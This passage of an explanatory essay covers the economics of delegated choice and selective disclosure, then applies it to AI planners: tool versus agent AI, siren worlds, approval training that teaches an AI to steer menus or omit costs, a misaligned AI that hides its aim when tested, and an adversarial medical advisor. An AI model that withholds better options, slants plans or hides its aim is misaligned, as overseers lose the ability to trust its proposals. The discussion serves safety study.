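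If every supplier stayed silent, the hospital would pay 3, so suppliers with a 4 or a 5 show their reports. The hospital then knows that a silent supplier has a 3 or less, and it offers 2. Now a supplier with a 3 does better by showing its report. That lowers the offer to silent suppliers to 1.5, so a supplier with a 2 shows its report too. Only a supplier with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing its report, so the hospital assumes that a silent supplier has a 1, the worst possible result. Economists call this process unravelling.

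This protection works only if the hospital is sure that the supplier has a report. In 1985 Ronald Dye worked out what happens when the supplier may not have one. If only 60 per cent of suppliers have a report and the hospital can't tell which, suppliers with a score of 1 or 2 keep quiet and pass for suppliers who never ran the test. The hospital pays about 2.4 for a silent supplier's system, which is more than either would get by showing its report.

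People may also infer less from silence than the theory predicts. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin reported in 2021 that in a laboratory version of this game, some participants showed good results and held back poor ones. Their counterparts were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

The director faces Dye's problem. Suppose that a good staffing plan exists with probability 0.6, and that the adviser knows of it whenever it exists. He always leaves it out, so she sees a page with only the booking system on it whether or not there is a staffing plan. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a plan exists, given that page, is

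(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6.

She has learned nothing from the page. Finding the plan would raise her payoff from 5 to 8, so a search certain to find it if it exists would be worth up to 0.6 × (8 − 5) = 1.8 to her.

If she thought the adviser had an even chance of being honest, she would learn a little from his silence, because an honest adviser would have shown her any staffing plan. The chance that one exists would fall to about 0.43, and a search would be worth only about 1.3. Knowing his motives for certain therefore only stops her from taking his silence as a sign that no plan exists.

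Suspicion also puts less pressure on the adviser than on the supplier. A hospital that distrusts a silent supplier pays less, and the lower price makes the supplier speak. The director's distrust doesn't add any options to the page, so she still buys the system. The economists Tan Gan and Yingkai Li draw the same distinction in *Screening for Choice Sets*, where an agent who conceals an option limits what the principal can do, whatever she believes.

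The threat of a search could change the adviser's behaviour. Suppose a search costs her 1.5. When she sees the system alone, she should search, because searching is worth 1.8. An adviser who expects this will prefer to offer the staffing plan and the system together, worth 7, since she could then gain at most 1 by searching, less than the search costs. But if he always did that, seeing the system alone would mean that no staffing plan existed, and she would stop searching. He could then hide the plan again without losing anything. She would have to keep searching, even when she expected to find nothing, to keep him offering the plan.

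### When is it reasonable to trust the menu?

A principal who ignored every menu would also lose information, because she can learn from an honest one. In an example Amartya Sen gave in 1993, someone who would happily accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea may leave if offered a choice between tea and cocaine, because he has learned something about his host. His behaviour looks inconsistent only if one assumes that a menu carries no information.

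In 1995 Birger Wernerfelt applied this idea to the compromise effect. Buyers often know how their needs compare with other people's but not which product would meet those needs. Someone who knows he is of average build but doesn't know his size can sensibly take the medium. Similarly, the director of an average hospital might choose the middle of three staffing levels, assuming that the range reflects what hospitals use.

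In Emir Kamenica's 2008 model, the seller chooses the range of products and knows how buyers think. Buyers can still learn about their own needs from the products on sale, which can produce the compromise effect. But the seller may also gain by adding an overly expensive product that makes the others look more suitable. The officials who put 40 next to 16 on a menu in the "Option C" style would be doing the same. The director's inference about staffing levels is therefore sound only if the adviser took the range from other hospitals and didn't build it around the option he favours.

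### When an agent recommends what will look good

An agent may mislead the principal even if he ranks the projects just as she does. *Pandering to Persuade* (Yeon-Koo Che, Wouter Dessein and Navin Kartik, 2013) studies such an agent, who values the fallback less than the principal does. He therefore has a reason to recommend whichever project she is most likely to accept.

Suppose longer opening hours are worth either 4 or 8 and a redesigned clinic is worth either 0 or 5, with the two values for each plan equally likely. Each plan is worth the same to both the director and the adviser, but doing nothing is worth 5.5 to the director and 0 to the adviser. Only the adviser knows the plans' true values, and the director can't check them.

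If the agent always named the better plan, he would recommend the redesign only when it was worth 5 and longer hours were worth 4. The principal would realize this and do nothing, which is worth 5.5 to her. He therefore recommends longer hours in that case too. She accepts because longer hours are worth 6 on average. But one time in four she gets a plan worth only 4, when he knew the redesign was worth 5 and she could have had 5.5 by doing nothing.

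She can do better by promising to accept the redesign four times out of five. When it is the better plan, recommending it gives the adviser 0.8 × 5 = 4 on average, as much as he would get from longer hours, so he loses nothing by being honest. Her own average rises from 6 to about 6.3. As *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* notes, Che, Dessein and Kartik found that the principal benefits from leaving the choice between a default and the agent's recommendation partly to chance. But she must be committed to her promise, because she would rather refuse the redesign each time he recommends it.

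### Announcing in advance what she will accept

An acceptance rule is a promise of this kind. In the setter model, a voter whose ideal budget is 10 could commit to rejecting anything above 10. She would then get exactly the budget she wanted, even if the superintendent wants to spend more. The rule is safe for her because she knows that a budget of 10 is possible. The director doesn't know which plans are possible, so a strict rule may make her reject the only good plan.

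*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) analyses this trade-off in the standard setting of delegated choice. The principal can check the project the agent brings her, but not which other projects he could have brought. She announces in advance which projects she will permit.

In the notation used earlier, a project is worth *X* to the principal and *Y* to the agent. Armstrong and Vickers's best rule, as *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* summarizes it, is to approve a project when

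*X* ≥ *r(Y)*

and to reject it otherwise. This holds if the projects' values are independent draws from one distribution and the number of projects says nothing about their quality. The function *r* depends on how many projects the agent is likely to have and how good they tend to be.

The bar depends on *Y* because the agent proposes a project he loves ahead of everything else he has found, including any that would be much better for the principal. He proposes a project he barely likes only when he has found nothing he prefers, so she gives up little by approving it. She can therefore accept almost any project that he gains little from, but should require a larger benefit to herself from those he is keen on.

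### A minimum standard for the hospital

The director could apply this by accepting any plan without the booking system that beats doing nothing, and accepting a plan with the system only if it is worth at least 6. As before, this minimum blocks the system alone, which is worth 5, but allows the staffing plan with the system, which is worth 7.

We again assume that a good staffing plan exists with probability 0.6, and ignore longer opening hours. We also assume that if the principal has no rule, the adviser hides the plan and offers only the system.

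| Situation | What she gets with no rule | What she gets with a standard of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A staffing plan exists (60%) | 5 | 7 |
| No staffing plan exists (40%) | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 5.4 |

The standard raises her payoff by 2 when there is a staffing plan and lowers it by 2 when there isn't, so it is worth having only if she thinks a plan is more likely than not to exist. Even then she doesn't get 8, because the adviser adds the system to the staffing plan.

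She might try to prevent that by raising the standard to 7.5. If the adviser still brought her the staffing plan whenever it existed, she would get 8 in those cases and 6 on average. But no proposal that met the new standard could get him the system, and since he doesn't care about waiting times, he would have no reason to tell her about the plan. If he kept quiet, she would get 3. When an agent cares only about his mission, like one of the officials in *Stacking the Deck*, an acceptance rule works only if it leaves him some way to pursue that mission.

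### Rejecting some proposals by lot

A principal who sets a strict standard loses out when the agent has nothing better to propose. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, Yingni Guo and Eran Shmaya show how she can reduce that loss by approving weaker proposals some of the time. They define her regret as the gap between the best project the agent had and what she gets on average, and they aim to minimize the largest possible regret. The principal doesn't need to know how likely each project is, so the method suits someone who faces a kind of decision for the first time.

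When the agent may propose only one project, the principal's best rule is to always approve a project that is good enough for her, and to approve any other with a probability that falls as the agent's gain from it rises. That way, he can't do better by hiding a project she would have liked more.

The director could also use a two-tier rule, always approving plans worth 6 or more and approving system-only proposals 95% of the time. An adviser who knew of a staffing plan would include it, because he would then be sure of selling the system. She would get 7 when a staffing plan existed and 4.9 on average when it didn't, or about 6.2 overall, compared with 5.4 under the strict standard. A small chance of rejection is enough here because the adviser loses nothing by adding staff to the proposal. If he disliked the extra work, she would have to reject system-only proposals more often.

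The rule helps the principal less when the project she wants is worth nothing to the agent. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, his favourite project is worth 1 to him and 0.5 to her, and that he may also have a project worth 0 to him and 1 to her. If she always approves his favourite, she loses 0.5 whenever he has both. If she always rejects it, she loses 0.5 whenever it is his only project. Approving it only sometimes doesn't help, since he prefers any chance of getting it approved to proposing a project worth 0 to him.

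The principal can halve this loss by letting the agent propose two projects. She promises to approve his favourite half the time if he proposes it alone, and to choose by coin toss if he proposes both. His favourite has an even chance either way, so he loses nothing by listing the other project. On average, she gets 0.75 instead of 1 when he lists both, and 0.25 instead of 0.5 when the favourite is all he has, so she loses 0.25 in each case.

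The table gives the largest regret under the best rules. Values are scaled so that the agent's best possible project is worth 1 to him, and a project can be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the principal.

| Least that any project is worth to the agent | Largest regret, one proposal | Largest regret, two or more proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

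Guo and Shmaya prove that a third proposal doesn't lower these figures further, though it can still give the principal a better result in particular cases. The agent lists the project he would have proposed anyway and the one she likes best. She gains because she has something better than a flat rejection to fall back on when she turns down his favourite.

A longer list can also help a principal who knows how many projects to expect. If she is nearly certain that the agent has three, she can promise to choose her favourite when he lists three and to reject everything when he lists fewer.

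The principal can also limit her loss by randomizing when the decision is about an amount. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent who knows the right amount and always wants a fixed amount more. Suppose the right amount can be anything from 0 to 1, the agent wants 0.5 more, and the principal's loss is the square of the error. If she lets him choose freely, or fixes the amount at 0.5 herself, her loss can be as large as 0.25. If she fixes it at 0.25 one time in three and otherwise lets him choose anything from 0.5 to 1, her average loss is at most about 0.19, whatever the right amount is.

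Their best rule always allows a low default amount, forbids the amounts just above it, and sometimes allows a higher range whose limits vary at random. The rule forbids small increases because the agent always wants slightly more than the default and would take a small increase whether or not it was needed. He accepts a large increase only when circumstances call for one. They suggest that a dean follows the same pattern when authorizing either a standard salary offer or a much higher one for an exceptional candidate.

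### How much of a full search can she secure?

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, compare a principal who delegates a search to an agent with one who searches herself. In their main model, the agent examines *n* options, each drawn independently from the same distribution, and proposes one. The principal knows *n* and the distribution of the options' value to her, and she can see the proposed option's value to her. If she rejects it, both get a payoff of 0. They prove that, whatever the agent wants, she can set a single acceptance threshold that guarantees her, on average, at least half of what she would get by examining the same *n* options herself and taking the best.

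The threshold *t* is the median worth of the best option, so that the best of the *n* options exceeds it half the time. If no option is worth exactly *t*, the proof is short. Half the time at least one option passes, and she then gets at least *t*, which contributes *t*/2 to her average. She also gets part of any excess above *t*. When only one option passes, the agent has to propose it even if he likes it least. For any given option, the chance that none of the others passes is at least one half. Her average is therefore at least

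½*t* + ½ Σ E[max(*X_i* − *t*, 0)] ≥ ½ E[max *X_i*],

where E stands for an average. The inequality holds because the best option can't be worth more than *t* plus the sum of every option's excess over *t*.

The argument comes from the theory of prophet inequalities, which concerns a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or leave each one. A gambler who sets a threshold takes the first prize that passes it. If a principal sets a threshold, the agent proposes the passing option he likes best, so his preferences order the options as time orders the prizes.

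The guarantee of half has to hold for every distribution and every agent. A principal who knows more about her own case can often do better, though she may need a different threshold. Suppose an adviser writes ten drafts, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to the principal. If she read them all and chose the best, she would get 9.1 on average.

| Threshold | Chance that some draft passes | Average if his tastes are unrelated to hers | Average if he prefers the drafts she likes least |
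|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| 7.25 | 96% | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| 9.33 (the median of the best draft) | 50% | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The median threshold gives the principal the guaranteed half of 9.1, the value of a full search, but she rejects everything half the time. When the adviser's tastes are unrelated to hers, she would do slightly better with no threshold. A threshold of 7.25 gets her most of the value of a full search, even if the adviser prefers whatever is worst for her.

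In other cases, either of the obvious rules gives the principal only about half of what she would get by searching for herself. Suppose a plan worth 1 to her is always available, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a plan worth 100 is available too. Searching for herself would give her 1.99 on average. If the agent gains only from the plan worth 1, he proposes it whenever she allows it, and she gets 1. If she forbids it, she gets 100 one time in a hundred, which also averages 1.

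The threshold doesn't depend on what the agent gains, so Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that it may matter more for the principal to know how hard the agent searched than how much he gains from the proposal. If her values and his are independent and vary smoothly, a threshold guarantees her 63 per cent of the value of a full search. If she can also see his gain and set a higher bar for the options he likes, the guarantee approaches 74.5 per cent as the number of options grows.

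In this main model, however, the agent can't choose what to work on. An adviser who spends nine of his ten drafts on the booking system changes the distribution on which the principal's threshold is based. Kleinberg and Kleinberg partly address this in a second model, where both sides know all the possible options but only the agent can find out, at a cost, which are feasible. The principal can again secure half of what her own search would yield, net of the cost of searching. To do so, she must consider each option's worth, its chance of being feasible and the cost of investigating it.

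The guarantee also weakens when options expire. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent who must propose or discard each option before he sees the next, as a financial adviser might with short-lived investments. With *n* options, the principal in the worst case gets only about 1/*n* of what she could get by searching for herself, so with 20 options she might get roughly a twentieth.

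The loss comes from the agent waiting too long. In one example from Braun and colleagues, the first investment is worth 8 to the client a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, and the adviser gets a commission of 3 either way. The second is always worth 4 to her, but his commission is usually 2 and sometimes 16. If she will accept the second investment when his commission is 16, he passes up the first one, hoping for that commission, even when the first is worth 8 to her. Her best rule is to refuse the second investment when his commission is 16. She then gets 4.25 on average, compared with 5 if she could choose for herself. Braun and colleagues find that the damage is much smaller when the agent's gains from different options vary less.

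### Getting the agent to show everything

Under a threshold rule, the agent has to propose only one good option and can hide the rest. Gan and Li look for rules under which he reveals every option he could offer. He can hide options but can't invent them, and the principal can judge an option perfectly once she sees it. They assume that, of any two possible agents, one has every option that the other has. The principal could threaten the agent with his worst outcome if he hides anything, but this works only if she knows the full list. Otherwise she can't tell a short but complete list from one he has trimmed, so her rule has to ensure that he never does better by hiding options.

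A principal can easily protect herself if the agent also benefits from the choices she makes when she has more options, but this is hard if he does worse the more options he reveals. In Gan and Li's example, a civil servant dislikes change but is the only one who knows how to carry out reforms. The minister wants the most radical reform available, in whichever direction she thinks is right. If she always chose the most radical reform he showed her, he would show her only mild ones.

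In that case, her best rule leaves him equally well off however much he reveals. If he can offer only mild reforms, she adopts one when she is confident about its direction and otherwise fights the civil service, an option both of them dislike. If he can offer radical reforms, she again acts only when she is confident, but otherwise leaves things as they are. She rewards his openness by using the radical reforms less often than she would like. Gan and Li prove that, in their model, a principal stops giving the agent a greater reward for a better list exactly when she leaves some good options partly unused.

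They also show that a principal is never worse off having more options of her own that don't depend on the agent. However, their ranking of agents is a strong assumption. One hospital adviser may know about staffing and another about software, so neither has everything the other has.

An agent may also show every option but play down the ones he dislikes. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) studies an agent who can undersell a project but can't oversell it. Its example is a hiring committee that prefers sociable candidates and can hide a programmer's certificates but can't forge any. If the agent could make any claim he liked, and a project's value to him were independent of its value to the principal, the principal would do no better than choosing at random.

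Because the agent can only undersell projects, the principal can do better with a cutoff. With two projects, her best rule keeps one always available and allows the other only if its reported worth reaches the cutoff. The agent then picks whichever available project he prefers. He gains nothing by underselling, because a lower report can only remove an option he might have wanted. If her values and his are independent, the cutoff equals the average worth of a project. If the two sets of values instead follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, the cutoff falls as their interests align more closely, so she gives more freedom to an agent who shares her aims. Goel and Hann-Caruthers expect a cutoff to remain best with more than two projects but have not proved it.

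### If she can't keep to the rule

The strict standard requires the director to act against her own interest when she decides. If she has set a standard of 6 and the adviser proposes only the system, she has to settle for 3 when she could have 5. If he expects her to give in and accept the system, he will hide the staffing plan. Guo and Shmaya point out that when a principal can't commit at all, the agent proposes only his favourite option, and she always approves it if it is at least as good for her as nothing.

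Some principals can reject every proposal, even if that leaves them with nothing, but can't make themselves choose the worse of two proposed projects. Such a principal loses the benefit of asking for a second proposal, because the agent will propose the project she prefers only if she will sometimes choose the one he prefers. Her best rule is therefore the one for single proposals.

An organization may be able to commit through its procedures. Guo and Shmaya cite Ross's 1986 survey of twelve large manufacturers, which uses a hypothetical employee to show how firms choose projects. The employee knows several ways to save energy at a heater but can propose only one. Division headquarters decides on projects under $1 million, while those from $1 million to $10 million go to a corporate committee. He has seen that the larger projects need enthusiastic support from managers who care little about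 cutting costs, so he proposes a small one.

The extra hurdles in that firm make larger projects less likely to be approved, although nobody there draws lots. Employees may favour larger projects because they want to build up their own departments, but they learn the odds by watching what happens to other people's proposals. A director who makes one large purchase in her career has no such record of decisions, so her adviser has less reason to believe that she will say no.

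### If she can't judge what a plan is worth

Most of these rules also require the principal to judge how good a proposed plan is. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe a model by Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart in which she can't check a proposal's worth and can only allow or rule out options beforehand, based on what she knows about them in general. In that model, no rule can guarantee her any fixed share of what she would get if she could see every option's worth.

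A principal who can pay to inspect options is better off. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, the agent may lie about what his proposal is worth, and the principal can inspect any option at a known cost. She could set a threshold and inspect only the option he proposes, or she could ignore him and inspect options herself. Inspecting his proposal can cost more than the proposal is worth, and searching without him can work very badly when there is one good option among many bad ones. But if asking him costs nothing and she picks whichever method suits her case, she gets at least a third of what the best possible rule would give her.

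The principal also has to know roughly what kinds of options exist. Hajiaghayi and Shin note that a principal who faces a single agent and knows nothing about the distribution of options can't guarantee herself any fixed share of what a full search would yield. Guo and Shmaya's rules don't need that knowledge, but they limit her loss on a known scale instead of guaranteeing a share. A principal who deals with the same agent many times can estimate the distribution as she goes, and Hajiaghayi and Shin list work on rules for doing so, including with an agent who looks ahead.

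The director's minimum standard works only if she can tell a plan worth 5 from one worth 6. If the adviser can convince her that the system is worth 6.5, she will approve the purchase she set the standard to block. She may also reject an honest adviser's good staffing plan if its benefits are hard to measure.

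## Is an AI that only proposes plans safe if a human makes the choice?

A person who must approve an AI system's plans can reject one they can see is bad. Their approval gives less protection against a plan that only looks good, or a list that leaves out better plans. Suppose the hospital director replaces her adviser with an AI system that writes plans but can't carry them out. Some researchers think this makes the system fairly safe, since it only supplies information. Others think the plans themselves can do harm.

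### The case for AI as a tool

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for AI that only proposes plans in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to be an agent pursuing goals. His example of an alternative, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the user ask for another.

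Karnofsky compared two programs, an agent and a tool. Both first calculate which action would most increase some measure, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action. The tool summarizes its calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and other actions that scored well. Nothing instructs the tool to maximize anything by influencing the user, so he saw "no reason to expect intentional trickery or manipulation". He accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first.

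*Tools versus agents* illustrates the advantage of having a human choose with the example of a system asked to prevent human suffering. The system might come up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, whereas a person who saw both would choose the second. The human check works here because anyone can see what is wrong with the first plan.

Karnofsky's argument depends on keeping the summary separate from any attempt to influence its reader. A program that prints its five highest-scoring plans in a fixed format meets that condition. But if developers train the program to write summaries that readers approve of, the summaries are also optimized, in their case for the reader's approval.

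### Dividing the work among several systems

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposed the open agency model, in which people would divide work among AI systems, as large organizations divide it, instead of building one system that both plans and acts. Several systems would propose plans and others would criticize them. Further systems would carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while others monitored the results. The design doesn't limit the systems' abilities, so any of them could be extremely capable.

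In a later essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that such systems need not have goals of their own, because developers select them for how well they perform tasks, whereas evolution selected animals for survival. He treats plans as information for decision-makers, who can choose one or ask for a revision. He says this structure reduces risk but does not eliminate it.

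The design relies on competing proposals, readable plans and separate evaluators. Competing proposals help most when a planner might leave out an option. If each of three planners has an even chance of missing the staffing plan, independently of the others, all three will miss it only one time in eight. If they learned from the same data and miss the same plans, all three will miss it half the time.

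Readable plans help the director notice an item that every plan includes, because the director can ask what the plans have in common, as President Obama did. Drexler has argued that people need to understand proposals more than the processes that develop them. But a readable proposal doesn't show what the planner left out. Drexler expects planners to discard most of the plans they generate, so whatever discards them can steer the choice. To find out what was left out, the director would need access to the discarded plans, or an evaluator that had seen them.

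Separate evaluators could spot when the planner has weakened an alternative to the plan it favors, if they could work out what a better version of that alternative would look like. They would be less useful if they had learned to favor the same plans as the planner.

One critic of the open agency model used information theory to question how much the final choice contributes. Choosing among *n* plans conveys at most log₂ *n* bits about what the principal wants, so a choice among three plans conveys less than 1.6 bits, and a choice among four billion conveys only about 32. A detailed plan contains thousands of bits, and the planner therefore settles nearly all of it. The critic suggested asking people for repeated feedback instead, and the requests for revision in Drexler's later essay could serve that purpose.

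Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) had a different objection, arguing that dividing AI into services either leaves out what makes AI powerful or puts enough general intelligence into one service to recreate the whole safety problem there. In Drexler's design, that service could well be the planner.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that "just make suggestions" is an instruction in English, but a program needs an exact rule for choosing what to suggest and how to explain it.

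Suppose the system recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People may be unable to check how the protein would fold, so they have to trust the recommendation. The developers could require explanations that people understand, but then the system has to choose explanations by their effect on the reader.

Yudkowsky wrote that if such a system aims for outcomes that score well by its own measure, it may give a false explanation that leads people to act as it predicts. If it aims only for accurate beliefs, it may choose a prediction that comes true because people believe it. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he takes his own life, which ends the disease at no cost.

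Yudkowsky also pointed out that no planner can examine every possible action. Its proposals therefore depend partly on which answers its methods find easily. An adviser who chooses to spend nine of his ten drafts on software neglects staffing plans, and a planner could neglect them in the same way without anyone having decided that it should.

These arguments show that a tool can fail, but not how much safety human approval adds. Yudkowsky said he hadn't made much progress on describing that gain precisely. A commenter on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, wrote that a failed tool would look much like a failed agent, but didn't completely deny that tools may be safer.

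People may also stop making the choice themselves. Yudkowsky noted that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking anyone, because getting human advice would take too much effort or add too little. In the same discussion, a systems administrator described first writing programs that answer questions, then letting the reliable ones act with minimal human input. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* quotes the writer Gwern's argument that AI systems limited to supporting humans will be less capable and less valuable than autonomous ones.

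In reply to an early version of this worry, Karnofsky argued that anyone who released an untested agent to gain power would be ignoring ordinary caution and probably wouldn't use the Singularity Institute's safety theory either. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes some developers building bounded planning services inside human control loops and others building agents that control more of the process themselves.

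### Searching for plans that look good

A thorough search can also harm a person who judges plans by how they look. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, argued this in 2014 using what he called siren worlds. He imagined an AI system that designs possible futures for people to inspect. A future is far more complicated than any test people could apply to it, so it could pass every test and still contain terrible things that nobody thought to look for.

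This can happen even if the system isn't malicious, because a search through enough possibilities will find such futures if they are possible. Armstrong also described "marketing worlds", which contain no hidden evil but are entirely optimized to impress the inspector. For example, a future in which everyone constantly announces how happy they are might score higher than one in which people are simply happy.

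As a smaller example, suppose that one in every 1,000 plans for the hospital produces excellent waiting-time figures by making the list so hard to join that patients give up. The director thinks this plan is worth 9, but it is really worth 0. Another 100 in every 1,000 are worth 8, and the rest are worth 4. She judges all of those correctly and approves whichever plan looks best.

If the AI system searches *n* plans at random, the chance that it finds at least one siren plan is

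1 − 0.999*ⁿ*.

| Plans searched | Chance that the best-looking plan is a siren | How good her choice looks on average | What it is worth on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1% | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 40 | 4% | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 10% | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 9.0 | 0.0 |

More searching helps her at first because it finds good plans. After about 40 plans, the growing chance of finding a siren outweighs that benefit, and the plan she chooses keeps looking better while its average worth falls. She can now end up with less than the 3 she would get by doing nothing, because that fallback limits her loss only if she can judge what each plan is worth.

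Showing her more than one plan doesn't solve the problem. If the system searches 10,000 plans and shows her the three that look best, all three will be siren plans more than 99 per cent of the time. She can choose freely, but whichever plan she picks will have the same hidden flaw.

The result depends on rare plans that look much better than they are. If worth and errors of judgement are instead independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, error accounts on average for half of the best-looking plan's apparent advantage, however many plans the system searches. The plan's worth still rises with more searching, from about 1.1 standard deviations above average with ten plans to 2.3 with 1,000. Armstrong's argument is therefore strongest for complicated plans, where a serious flaw could be hidden in many places, and weaker for simple plans that people judge with ordinary errors.

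Siren worlds may be rarer than good futures, since a siren world needs both the harm and the means of concealing it. Armstrong argued that a good future would still have to compete with futures in which all resources go into looking good.

He recommended searching less, or choosing an acceptable plan instead of the one that looks best. In the hospital example, the director could take the first plan that looks worth at least 8. She would look at about ten plans on average, and about 1 per cent of the plans she accepted would be sirens. Her average would be 7.9, higher than in any row of the table. But this works only if the plans reach her in random order. If the system has already sorted them by their chance of approval, the first one she sees is the one most likely to be approved out of a long search.

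Eli, an online commenter, sketched a similar planning system that generates hundreds or perhaps millions of plans and ranks them by how much a person would like them. Eli almost wrote that it should rank them by how likely the person was to approve them, but realized that this would reward plans that deceive the person. Ranking plans by how much the person would like them helps only if the system can predict how much they would like a plan's real consequences, including those they would overlook.

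### How steering can arise without intent

Training an AI system on human approval can also teach it to write menus that steer the person choosing. Suppose it sometimes offers the director two strong plans, and sometimes one strong plan and two weak ones. When she sees two strong plans, she approves one 70 per cent of the time and otherwise postpones the decision, like the doctors who prescribed neither of two similar drugs. When she sees one strong plan and two weak ones, the choice is easy, so she approves a plan 90 per cent of the time.

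Now suppose that after each round of training, the share of each kind of menu is proportional to its previous share multiplied by its approval rate. The odds of the second kind then rise by a factor of 9/7 each round. If it starts as 1 per cent of menus, it makes up 61 per cent after 20 rounds and 95 per cent after 30. The system has learned to weaken the rivals without having a favourite or needing to represent what the director is missing.

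An item that appears in every plan can spread in a similar way. If people are less likely to approve menus that mention the cost of a booking system, training favours leaving the cost out. The AI may then keep including the booking system in every plan because earlier plans did so and nobody objected.

This arithmetic shows how the process could work, but it doesn't show that existing systems work this way. Drexler rejects the picture of AI systems that compete to survive, but he still worries about systems that become very good at giving people what they appear to want. He compares them with social media algorithms that increase engagement while causing addiction and polarization.

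A system that uses the options it offers to pursue its own aim should behave differently from one that has only learned what gets approved. One possible test comes from the setter model, in which an agent that wants as much spending as possible proposes more when the fallback gets worse. A system that has only learned to get approval has no reason to push spending up. If it is unsure of the principal's ideal, its safest choice is to propose something close to its best guess of that ideal.

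| Test | A system that has learned what gets approved | A system with its own favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Make the fallback worse | Has no reason to move further from the principal's ideal | Asks for more of what it favours |
| Offer a choice between likely approval and an item it often includes | Drops the item | Accepts some risk of rejection to keep it |
| Retrain it with people who have different tastes | Its menus change to suit them | It keeps trying to include the same item |
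| Compare its plans for unrelated tasks | The slant depends on what people approve for each task | The plans repeatedly serve the same aim |

None of these tests is conclusive. People who like new technology might approve plans that include software so often that the system learns to put software in every plan, which would look like an aim of its own. And a system that does have its own aim might behave well whenever it recognized a test. The difference still matters for choosing a remedy, because changing what people reward should help with the first kind of system but might only teach the second to hide its aim better.

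### How hard is it to recognize a manipulative plan?

The person choosing might have another AI system check the plans for manipulation. In an online exchange with Wei Dai, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If an attacker writes many messages and picks the one it expects to influence someone most, an equally capable defender should be able to predict that influence too.

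A director who checks the plans of a far more capable system by herself is poorly protected against being steered, but she is better protected if a checker as capable as the system works for her. Christiano proposed that the checker explain the mistake she was about to make, or warn her before she read the system's message. Debate between AI systems builds on a related idea.

Dai wasn't convinced that equal ability would be enough. He imagined an attacker who imitates an ordinary conversation about what is morally right and gradually leads someone to a conclusion the attacker has chosen. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell good philosophical arguments from bad ones, so the checker might not find an error. It could instead flag messages that the apparent sender would be unlikely to write, but then it might also block messages from people who had honestly changed their minds.

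Christiano acknowledged the related difficulty that the attacker can see the messages it decided against and the defender can't. The same is true of plans. Suppose a system writes five sensible plans and shows the director only the one that most benefits whatever it favours. That plan may contain nothing suspicious, so she would have to see the other four to know how the system chose it.

Christiano answered that a pattern would appear over time. Suppose the checker knows the favourite and can tell whether a plan is among the fifth of all sensible plans that serve it best. An honest system would propose such a plan 20 per cent of the time, but one that always picks the most favourable of five sensible plans would do so 67 per cent of the time. An honest system would propose six or more such plans in fewer than one in 150 runs of ten decisions. A single decision gives much weaker evidence,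 and a checker that doesn't know the favourite has to look for many possible patterns at once. This defence therefore works better for a hospital that buys equipment every week than for a director making one large purchase.

### A formal model of advice from a possibly misaligned AI

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) model a principal who must decide which patients should receive a risky treatment without knowing whether an AI system is working for or against her. She gains 1 for each patient she treats correctly, loses 1 for each she treats wrongly, and gets 0 for each she leaves untreated.

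In one example, the person who decides knows that 40 per cent of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. Without advice she treats nobody, because treatment would make most patients worse off, and her payoff is 0. She then gives the AI a characteristic that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks how it relates to their need for treatment.

In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. She treats that group and averages 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the facts are the same, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group does. This report is consistent with what she knew, because two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent. She treats the larger group, in which nobody needs treatment, and averages −0.6.

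She makes every decision herself, checks the report against her data and chooses the best action it supports, yet she can end up worse off than if she had never asked. If these were the only two possibilities, using the advice would pay only if she thought the AI was more than 60 per cent likely to be working for her, since

0.4*p* − 0.6(1 − *p*) > 0 only when *p* > 0.6.

Fudenberg and Liang show that the doctor can reduce the damage by limiting how many patients the advice can affect. Suppose that only 25 per cent need treatment and she gives the AI a characteristic that picks out 1 per cent of patients. A false report can then lead her to make the wrong choice for at most that 1 per cent. She knows that too few patients need treatment for any claim about the other 99 per cent to justify treating them all. For the same reason, she can gain only a little from honest advice.

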